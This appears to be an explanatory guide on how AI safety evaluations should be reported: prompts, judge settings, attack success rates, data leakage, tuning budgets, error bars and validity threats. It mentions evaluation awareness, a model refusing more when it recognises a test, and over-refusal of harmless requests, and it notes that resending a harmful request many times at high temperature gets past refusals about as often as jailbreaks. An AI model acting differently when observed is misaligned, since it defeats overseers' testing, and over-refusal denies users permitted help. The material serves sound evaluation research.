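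### What saved outputs, hashes and open models can repair

If a closed model may change or vanish, the next best thing is a record of what it did. Liu and colleagues released:

- the models' answers and the judge's scores from their main experiments;
- the prompt templates they had fixed before the runs, with a hash of each prompt;
- the human labels and the instructions given to the labellers;
- the code for the statistics;
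- a manifest listing the result files, with SHA-256 hashes for the older sets of outputs;
- the exact revision of gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model they used in one analysis.

They say plainly that closed aliases can change, so the saved outputs are the evidence for those runs.

Saved outputs let readers who distrust the judge, claude-opus-4.8, score the same answers with another model or read the answers themselves. Liu and colleagues rescored the answers with GPT-5.5, and the main comparison came out the same way. But a critic who suspects that a different system prompt would have removed the effect needs new outputs, and can't get them if the model is no longer available.

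Authors can't always share their models' outputs either. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical language models, logged the raw outputs but left them out of its public files because they contain text from licensed datasets. Other researchers have to request them.

A hash is a code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. Readers can use it to confirm that the prompts or outputs they downloaded are the ones the authors hashed. It doesn't show that the outputs came from the named model or that the authors included every run, because a made-up or incomplete file can be hashed too.

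Anyone who keeps the weights of an open-weight model and has the hardware can rerun it years later. Baltes and colleagues recommend including such a model so that others can repeat at least part of the study, though they note that the outputs may still not match exactly. An open model also may not behave like the closed one. Liu and colleagues found a large effect in Google's Gemini but no substantial effect in the open-weight models they tested. Someone who reran only the open models could confirm the result for those models, but not the effect in Gemini.

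### A vague paragraph, rewritten

Here is how the invented refusal study might describe its methods, with made-up companies and models:

> We evaluated AcmeChat on a set of harmful prompts. An LLM judge scored the responses. The model refused 94% of requests.

And here it is with the details filled in, assuming that nothing in the requests or answers is dangerous to publish:

> We tested acme-4-2026-08-14, a closed model from Acme, through Acme's programming interface on 7 and 8 September 2026. Acme does not disclose its size, and we did not fine-tune it. We requested temperature 0.7 and at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and left the other settings at their defaults, listed in settings.json. The interface does not report the temperature it applied. The system fingerprint changed once, after 600 calls, but the refusal rate was 94% both before and after. Our system prompt was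 "You are a helpful assistant." Acme may add instructions that we cannot see. Each user message contained one request, and every call started a new conversation, with no memory and no tools. We wrote the 500 requests ourselves (requests.csv). Before the main test, we tried three system prompts (prompts.csv) on 50 other requests. The model refused 45, 46 and 48 of them, and we kept the shortest prompt, which produced 46 refusals. In the main test, run.py sent each request three times and resent 11 calls that timed out. We did not edit any answers. The judge was beta-2-2026-06-01, a closed model from Beta, which we ran at temperature 0 through Beta's interface on 9 September. Its prompt, printed in the appendix, defines a refusal as an answer that gives no usable help, however it opens. It classed 1,410 of the 1,500 answers (94%) as refusals. For 437 of the 500 requests (87%), it classed all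 three answers as refusals. Two authors labelled 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and settled six disagreements by discussion. They classed 182 as refusals and the judge classed 188. The judge wrongly classed eight helpful answers as refusals and two refusals as helpful. We ran the same test on our own computers with Gamma-30B, an open-weight model (revision 4e1b7c), which refused 81% of the time. We release all requests, answers, verdicts and code, with a hash of each file.

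The new version is far longer, but not all of it has to go in the main text. The rules of Baltes and colleagues require the model version, chosen settings and dates to be in the paper, but allow the full set of prompts to go in the supplementary material.

The extra detail also changes what the result means. According to the original sentence, the model refused 94% of *requests*, but 94% was the share of *answers* that were refusals. By the judge's count, someone who made each request three times would have got help with 13% of the requests.

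The judge also looks worse, because it caught only 10 of the 18 answers in the sample that helped with a harmful request. It agreed with the authors' labels on 190 of 200 answers (95%), but a judge that called every answer a refusal would have agreed on 91%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.64. Based on the authors' labels, the rate of harmful help was probably closer to 9% than to the 6% implied by the headline refusal rate.

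## How far can an unreported setting change a safety result?

Experiments have found that seemingly minor details, like the temperature or the wording of the judge's prompt, can move a safety score by 20 percentage points or more and change which of two models looks safer. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark and on how close the models were to begin with.

### Forty-eight ways to run one test

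In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues tested three open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used five benchmarks related to alignment. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks for refusals of harmless requests. For each benchmark, they varied four settings:

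- the prompt template (a bare question, one that gives the model a role, a detailed instruction, or a request to reason step by step);
- the decoding settings (temperature 0, 0.3 or 0.7);
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five);
- the scoring method, which either extracts a label from the model's written answer or calculates which of the listed answers the model finds most probable.

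Written answers allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. The probability method doesn't use sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with the probability method, so it has 12 configurations. The full grid across three models has 612 scores.

The flip rate measures how often a comparison between two models, A and B, reverses. It is min(N₊, N₋)/|C|, where N₊ is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ is the number in which B does, and |C| is the total number. In an invented example with 48 configurations, A wins 30, loses 16 and ties 2, so the flip rate is 16/48, or 0.33. Someone who wanted B to look better would have 16 configurations to choose from. A rate of 0 means that the ranking never reverses, and the maximum is 0.5.

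| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest flip rate for any pair | Orderings of the three models reached (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.48 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.44 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.35 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.29 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore have published any ranking of the three models. Li and colleagues consider temperature 0.7 and the step-by-step template less standard than the other choices. When those two are excluded, five of the six possible orderings still occur on XSTest. The highest flip rate remains 0.41 on TruthfulQA but drops to zero on CrowS-Pairs.

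The scoring method had some of the largest effects. Changing it alone moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by as much as 47 points. The models ranked in the same order under all 12 probability-scored configurations of that benchmark, while the 36 configurations with written answers had a top flip rate of 0.36. Part of the 0.48 flip rate therefore comes from mixing two different measurements. Mixing doesn't explain the reversals on ToxiGen or XSTest, where written answers alone gave a flip rate at least as high as the full set.

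The flip rate counts a win by one question as much as a win by 30 points. Averaged over all configurations, the three models scored 81%, 80% and 76% on ToxiGen, and models that close will swap places easily. A high flip rate is a good reason to distrust a published ranking, but it doesn't show that either model's behaviour varies much.

### How far the results extend

Li and colleagues used small models and compressed their weights to four bits to fit them on consumer hardware. Each benchmark used one fixed set of 292 or 295 questions. The researchers also chose the configurations by hand, so a flip rate of 0.48 is not the probability that a published comparison is wrong.

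They checked some of these limits. When they reran 54 of the scores with uncompressed weights, the median change was 1.7 points, although one score moved by 20.7. The ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 34-billion-parameter Yi in at most four configurations per benchmark. The gap between each model's best and worst scores shrank to under 7 points on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, but was still between 28 and 63 points on TruthfulQA and BBQ. Greater size seems to largely remove the problem on some benchmarks and not on others, but they tested only two model families.

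An early version of the study's code cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the question. After the researchers fixed this and seven other bugs, individual scores changed by up to 51 points. A list of settings would not have revealed the missing questions, because the settings were correct but the code didn't follow them.

### One benchmark name, several measurements

In a side study, Li and colleagues ran the uncompressed Qwen model through three widely used evaluation harnesses with the same nominal settings: no worked examples, no random sampling, 300 questions and the same random seed. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the harnesses included, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a difference of 22.7 points.

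The three harnesses measured different things under the name TruthfulQA. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. HELM also ranks the answers by probability, but its format first joins the pieces of the question together. Inspect labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters, so a model that favours a particular letter could lose points only in Inspect. Each harness also drew its own 300 questions, which probably explains some of the 22-point gap, though random draws of that size would rarely produce a gap that large. A paper could have accurately described all three scores as "TruthfulQA, zero examples, no sampling".

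### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

A less worrying explanation for much of this is rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong when the model phrases them unexpectedly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that it causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on benchmarks of general ability. One model's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored by answer probabilities, but barely varied when a judge model compared its written answers with the answer key. The switch also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. *SafetyRepro* used rigid scoring throughout, so some of its reversals probably have the same cause.

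Reporting the scoring method is especially important in safety tests, even when a judge model does the scoring. Science questions have an answer key, but a judge in a safety test has to decide what counts as harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt with the same definition of harm and had one judge model apply them to the same answers to HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was over requests for copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, including chemical and biological weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was right.

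Judges that apply different definitions of harm disagree far more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models to the requests in five safety benchmarks, then scored every answer by all five benchmarks' methods. For the requests in ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe. JailbreakBench's method rated only 12% of the same answers unsafe, because it requires specific harmful details, while ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe.

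Larger models are affected too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice but lost by 75% to 60% in open-ended form. A judge model scored the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones, so the reversal could come from the format, the scoring or both. Gringras also calculated that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings in the wider study.

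The wording of the harmful request can also change the result, even when the scoring stays the same. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) covers five models and several rewordings of each request, including back-translations. Of the requests a model handled safely in the standard wording, 5–13% got an unsafe answer in at least one other wording.

### When can readers compare attack success rates?

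Papers on jailbreaks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. For a fair comparison, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and must do so accurately. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

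They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper on Llama 2, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack generated one answer per request.

Extra attempts can account for a gap of that size. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For an attack that works 10% of the time:

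| Attempts per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Two papers could test the same attack on the same model and report 10% and 99.5%, and both would be right.

Readers can't use the formula to convert one published rate into another, because p varies between requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests on a single attempt. The first has a 10% chance of answering any request on each attempt, so ten attempts raise its rate to 65%. The second always answers the same tenth of requests and never the rest, so its rate stays at 10% however often the attacker asks. Readers can tell these models apart only if the paper reports results for each request or for several numbers of attempts.

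Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature affects this spread. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models 49 times in each of 49 decoding configurations. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so more of them succeeded at least once over repeated attempts. A paper that reports the number of attempts but not the temperature therefore only partly explains its result.

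Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. In another paper's tests of 17 jailbreaks, the best one succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B when it had about 50 attempts at each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same requests 50 times at temperature 2.0, without any jailbreak, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little, but authors who claim that a jailbreak works should show that it beats repeating the request.

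The other condition is accuracy, which judge models can fail to meet by making different kinds of error on different models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet on average it would report harmful-answer rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if, for example, it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% of the second's. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

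Sampling only one answer per request also loses information. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, and less often at high temperatures.

### Which settings to report, and what one configuration can't show

The evidence is strongest for reporting how answers were scored, including whether the questions were multiple-choice, what counted as harmful, and the exact judge prompt or text-matching rule. Papers should also give the harness's version number and preferably publish its code, since readers could not have discovered the truncated prompts from its name or a list of settings. For attacks, readers need the number of attempts per request, the rule for combining their results, and the temperature. Papers should also report the wording of the prompts and the number of worked examples, although better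 scoring might reduce their effects.

Even a complete list of settings describes only one configuration. In the earlier invented example, A scores higher than B in 30 reasonable configurations and lower in 16. A team that runs one of the 30 and reports every setting can truthfully write that A scored higher. Anyone who reproduces the study will get the same result, and nobody will learn that B would have scored higher in the other 16.

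Li and colleagues propose a disclosure template, the GRID card, that covers this gap. Like other checklists, it includes each setting and the resulting score. It also includes the lowest, average and highest scores across a stated set of other configurations, how often the ranking or a pass/fail verdict changed, and what the authors did not vary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose configurations that suit its model, and suggest that someone other than the company should control the template for official use.

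Authors can give readers some idea of how stable a result is without running all 48 configurations. Both Zhang and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another 60%, a second judge prompt and a second set of wordings may be enough. Models a few points apart need a wider check, unless the authors report that the test doesn't separate them.

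## What should a paper say about data, hyperparameters and chance?

Even if a paper discloses every prompt and setting, the refusal rate it reports can depend heavily on which requests the authors excluded, how long they tuned their method, or which of several training runs they picked.

The REFORMS checklist covers data in more detail than the conference checklists. Its 32 questions fall into eight modules: study goals, computational reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, data leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and generalisability. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and they exclude papers that only develop a new method. It is therefore only a loose fit for a paper on a new safety-training method, but its questions about data make sense for any study that generalises from a set of test items.

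### Which data, and what happened to them

A dataset's name, like a chatbot's, doesn't tell readers enough about what was used. In the guidelines to their *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor and colleagues ask for a permanent link to the exact version, the time and place of collection, and an account of who labelled the items and how. NeurIPS and ARR also ask for the licence. If people decided which requests counted as harmful, the paper should include the instructions they were given, for the same reason that it should include the judge's prompt.

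The choice of dataset can determine the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers at a much lower rate than the original on one safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but at a higher rate on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Researchers who ran only one of the two could have reported that the training made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which they chose.

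REFORMS has three questions on preprocessing, the steps between the raw data and the data used in the analysis. Authors should state which items they excluded and why, how they handled corrupt or impossible items, and every transformation in order, preferably in a flow chart. Removing duplicates and filtering out unsuitable requests both count as preprocessing.

Excluding data can change a result more than one might expect. Suppose a team sends a model 540 requests and drops 40 because the judge gave no clear verdict on the answers. The model refused 470 of the remaining 500, or 94%. If all 40 unclear answers were in fact helpful, the model refused only 87% of the 540 requests.

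Most researchers who build refusal tests would find it hard to answer the REFORMS question on whether their data represent the population their claim is about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark requests were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

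Authors should release the data with the paper if they can. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. The researchers who asked could not get the data for 93% of the papers.

### Data leakage

*Data leakage* happens when a flaw in how researchers collect, split or process data lets a model score well using information it wouldn't have in real life. Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. If the two parts overlap, the model can score well on the test by memorizing the shared examples.

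Kapoor and colleagues describe 21 papers on predicting premature birth. Premature births are the minority, so the researchers "oversampled" them, adding copies or near-copies of the rare cases to balance the data. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets.

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 pregnancies, of which 50 ended early. If researchers copy the early ones until each appears 19 times, then move a random fifth of all the records into the test set, almost every premature birth in the test set will have a copy in the training set. A model that has memorised those records will look like an excellent predictor. Splitting first and oversampling only the training part prevents this. A paper that says "we oversampled the minority class and used an 80/20 split" doesn't tell the reader which came first.

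The three REFORMS questions on leakage ask for arguments as well as facts:

- Why can the authors be sure that preprocessing and modelling used only the training data?
- How did they deal with duplicates and related items, such as several scans of one patient, that could fall on both sides of the split?
- Why is each input to the model legitimate? A commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after they have diagnosed sepsis.

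The second question is the most relevant to safety training. Suppose a team writes 50 jailbreak templates, puts 20 harmful requests into each, trains a model to refuse a random 80% of the resulting 1,000 prompts, and tests it on the rest. Nearly every template in the test set will also have appeared in training, so a high refusal rate might mean only that the model has learned to refuse those templates. The team could check this by putting all the prompts from each template in either the training set or the test set.

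Leakage is common. An earlier survey that Kapoor and colleagues cite found it in hundreds of papers across 17 fields.

Researchers who test somebody else's model can't prevent *contamination*, which occurs when the developer has trained the model on the test items. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen items. A model may also refuse a well-known harmful request because its developer trained it on that request. Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's training data, but they can state when the requests became public, say that the overlap is unknown, and report results separately for requests they wrote themselves and kept private.

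### Reporting the search as well as the winner

Reporting a learning rate of 0.0001 lets someone rerun the final training, but it doesn't show whether the researchers tried one learning rate or two hundred. Few of the papers in the *Show Your Work* survey described their hyperparameter search.

Dodge, Card and colleagues want authors to report the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, how they chose which values to try, and the criterion for selecting the final values. One sentence can cover all of this: "For each method, we drew 20 learning rates at random between 0.00001 and 0.001, trained once with each, and kept the one with the fewest harmful answers on 400 validation requests." Validation data are items set aside for making such choices, separate from the final test. REFORMS also includes a justification for the range.

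The number of trials matters because the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few, even if nothing about the method has improved. *Show Your Work* includes a formula for the size of this effect. If researchers try n settings at random, the expected score of the best one is

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

where V is the score of a single random trial and the sum runs over every possible score v. The first term in the brackets is the chance that all n trials score v or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best is exactly v. In practice, authors estimate these probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the calculation needs no new experiments.

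Suppose that a random setting of some safety-training method is equally likely to score 70, 75, 80, 85 or 90 on a safety test. With two trials, the chance that the better one scores 90 is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. Doing the same for each score and adding up gives:

| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 87.9 |

Now suppose a team compares this method with an older baseline that is exactly as good, with the same five equally likely scores. If the team tries five settings of its own method and one of the baseline, on average it will report an improvement of about eight points, entirely because of the four extra trials. Readers can't detect this if the paper gives only the winning settings.

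A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge, Card and colleagues point out, more tuning of that method wouldn't change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. In one of their experiments, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple statistical model had the higher expected accuracy with budgets below 10 trials, and a neural network did with larger budgets. Both models are now dated, but the same crossover could happen with any two methods that need different amounts of tuning.

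Giving each method the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. One method's search range may already reflect years of experience, and a single trial of one method may take far more compute than a trial of another. Copying a baseline's published settings is also risky. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected training data, reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail to transfer to others.

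*RepSelect* (2026), another paper on the same task, is an example of good reporting. It gave every method 30 trials, with the same target to minimise and the same limit on damage to the model's general abilities. Its main chart averages each method's ten best trials. The paper acknowledges that this is optimistic for all the methods and could favour those whose results vary most, so it also shows the median trial. The median favoured the paper's own method even more, because typical trials of most baselines achieved almost no forgetting.

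The formula assumes that researchers chose settings at random, which isn't true of tuning by hand. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula can count the same trial twice. If the five scores above came from five actual trials, the formula would put the expected best of five at 87.9, although the best score was 90. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) added confidence bands. If a paper lists the score of every trial, readers can use whichever estimator they prefer.

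A paper should also say which data the authors used to choose the version they report. If they chose it by its score on the test set, the reported score is inflated in the same way as the best of five. The International Network calls tuning on the reporting data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no item in more than one set. It also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones. The guidance covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal tests, but tuning a system prompt on the same 500 requests that produce the headline score also inflates that score.

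### What counts as a run?

"We report the average of five runs" can describe very different experiments, depending on what the researchers repeated.

| What the researchers repeated | What the spread shows |
|---|---|
| Asking the same model the same questions | Luck in how the model picks its words |
| Training the model again with a new random seed | Luck in training |
| Testing on a new set of items | Luck in which items they happened to use |

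The random seed used in training can substantially change a model's safety score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same parameters, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness with every seed, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect, but it wouldn't have been enough to show that a defence lowered the score by 0.05.

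Retraining is expensive, so authors sometimes repeat only the step of generating answers. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models both safe and helpful, did not retrain every model from several seeds for this reason. Instead, it kept each trained model fixed, generated five answers per prompt for two of its seven models, and found that the results barely changed. The paper states that this doesn't replace retraining. Calling the check "five seeds" would have misled most readers into thinking the models had been retrained.

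It is still worth collecting repeated answers to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three, because for one Llama model the majority verdict from three answers matched the majority verdict from 20 about 95% of the time. But a majority verdict is too lenient for some purposes. It counts a prompt as safe even if eight of 20 answers are harmful, so a paper should also report the share of harmful answers.

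Authors should say whether their main result comes from a single run or is the mean or best of several, as ARR requires. They should also say whether error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error, according to NeurIPS guidance reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, while the standard error describes the uncertainty of their mean. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so readers need to know which one the bars show.

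The right width for error bars also depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The second needs wider error bars, because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark when there is no clear difference on the wider population. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider population, such as whether a model refuses a type of request in general, not just the 500 examples in a test.

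### No harmful answers in 300 trials

The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. If a model gives no harmful answers, p is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the model is never harmful. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the formula on small tests. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code.

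If a model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the model would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of 0.99%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as about 3/n when there are no events in n trials.

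Observing no harmful answers in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers per million requests. This upper bound assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

Rarer harms need much larger tests. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 prompts to rule out a rate of 1% with this confidence, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low would take three million trials.

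Kaur also defends such tests against the charge that they are nearly worthless. Finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Authors make this difference visible when they report the upper bound on the harm rate instead of writing "no harmful outputs observed".

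### When 300 items are fewer than 300 trials

All these figures assume the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten variations on each of 30 templates, a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so the test provides less information than 300 unrelated prompts would.

A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers a model that represents the clusters directly, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the harm rate vary between templates. With the same ρ, the beta-binomial gives a bound of about 1.4%.

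*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this dependence. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating them, they can be more than three times as large as those papers typically report. Bowyer and colleagues found that they too are unreliable on small tests. They fail completely when no answers are harmful, because the outcomes are then identical and the clustered standard error is zero. Authors can't estimate ρ from such a test either, so they have to take it from another experiment or assume a cautious value, and say which they did.

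Repeated answers to the same request are also clusters. A team that sends 100 requests three times each has 300 answers, but if the model always treats the same request the same way, the team has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Kaur found an example of this confusion in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. The company tested 328 prompts with five answers each, 1,640 in all, and reported that four *prompts* had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can work out that the rate per prompt was probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but not the rate per answer, because the card omits the number of harmful answers.

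The unit is larger still for human attackers. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each based on the last reply, as one attempt. A second independent attempt means starting again with a different person or seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that researchers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that testing both models on the same items and analysing the difference on each item usually gives a more precise comparison. Readers can do this analysis themselves if researchers release both models' results for every item, but not if they report only the two averages.

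## What should authors say about limitations and conflicts of interest?

Error bars show how far luck could have moved a result. They don't cover a test that measures the wrong thing, or a researcher with a reason to prefer one answer. Authors have to describe those problems in words, and many limitations sections read like this invented one:

> Our study has some limitations. Language models are non-deterministic and may be biased. We tested a limited number of models and prompts, and our results may not generalise. Future work should explore these issues.

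These limitations apply just as well to almost any other paper on language models, so they don't help a reader decide how far to trust the 94% refusal rate. Baltes and colleagues warn that lists of generic problems leave reviewers unable to tell which risks applied to the study. They also cite a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 papers on security and software engineering, which found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls it found.

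### Four kinds of threat

Researchers commonly sort threats to validity into four kinds.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its name suggests. Suppose every harmful request in a refusal test contains a word like "bomb" or "kill". A model that refuses anything with those words would get a near-perfect score, but it would also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. Authors could check whether the score reflects only wording by adding harmless requests that contain the alarming words and harmful requests that don't.

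*Internal validity* is the extent to which a study shows that the claimed cause produced the result. Suppose a team reports that safety training raised a model's refusal rate from 80% to 94%, but the team tested the trained model with a new system prompt that included an instruction to decline anything dangerous. The prompt could account for some or all of the rise. Testing both versions of the model with both prompts would separate the two effects.

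*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the study. For example, a model that recognises a test may refuse more often than it would with real users. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among three limits of tests that outsiders run on a finished model just before release. The second is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The third is that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself.

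*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data support the conclusion. If one model refuses 94 of 100 requests and another refuses 91 of a different 100, the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 percentage points, so the data don't establish which model refuses more.

Some threats fit under several headings, and which one authors choose matters much less than whether they name the threat. Evaluation awareness, for example, could also count as a construct problem, because the score partly measures how well the model detects tests. Baltes and colleagues use a slightly different list, which replaces statistical conclusions with reliability and adds ethical and environmental concerns.

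### Threat, mitigation, remainder

Baltes and colleagues require authors to present limitations "without defensiveness or obfuscation". Authors must discuss whether the results would hold for other models and at other times, whether test data could have leaked into training, how they ensured the quality of any subjective judgements, and what they did to make the results reliable. Reviewers should check that each mitigation is concrete and matches a stated limitation. Baltes and colleagues also advise planning mitigations when designing the study, because many are impossible after the data have been collected.

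One of their examples is ClassEval, a test of how well models write code. Its developers wrote the tasks by hand to limit leakage, tried their prompts on separate tasks because small changes in wording can shift scores, and reported results with random sampling switched off.

For the invented refusal study, a useful limitations section might contain these four entries:

| Threat | What the authors did | What remains |
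|---|---|---|
| The judge counts helpful answers as refusals | Labelled 200 answers themselves | The judge missed 8 of 18 helpful answers, so the refusal rate is probably nearer 91% than 94% |
| The requests don't resemble real misuse | Wrote 500 new requests | Every request is a single message, so the result doesn't cover longer conversations |
| The model recognises the test | Nothing | The refusal rate with real users could be lower |
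| Acme changes or withdraws the model | Recorded dates and fingerprints, and also tested an open-weight model | Outsiders may never be able to repeat the main result |

The third row may be the most useful, because a reader of the generic paragraph could easily have assumed that somebody checked.

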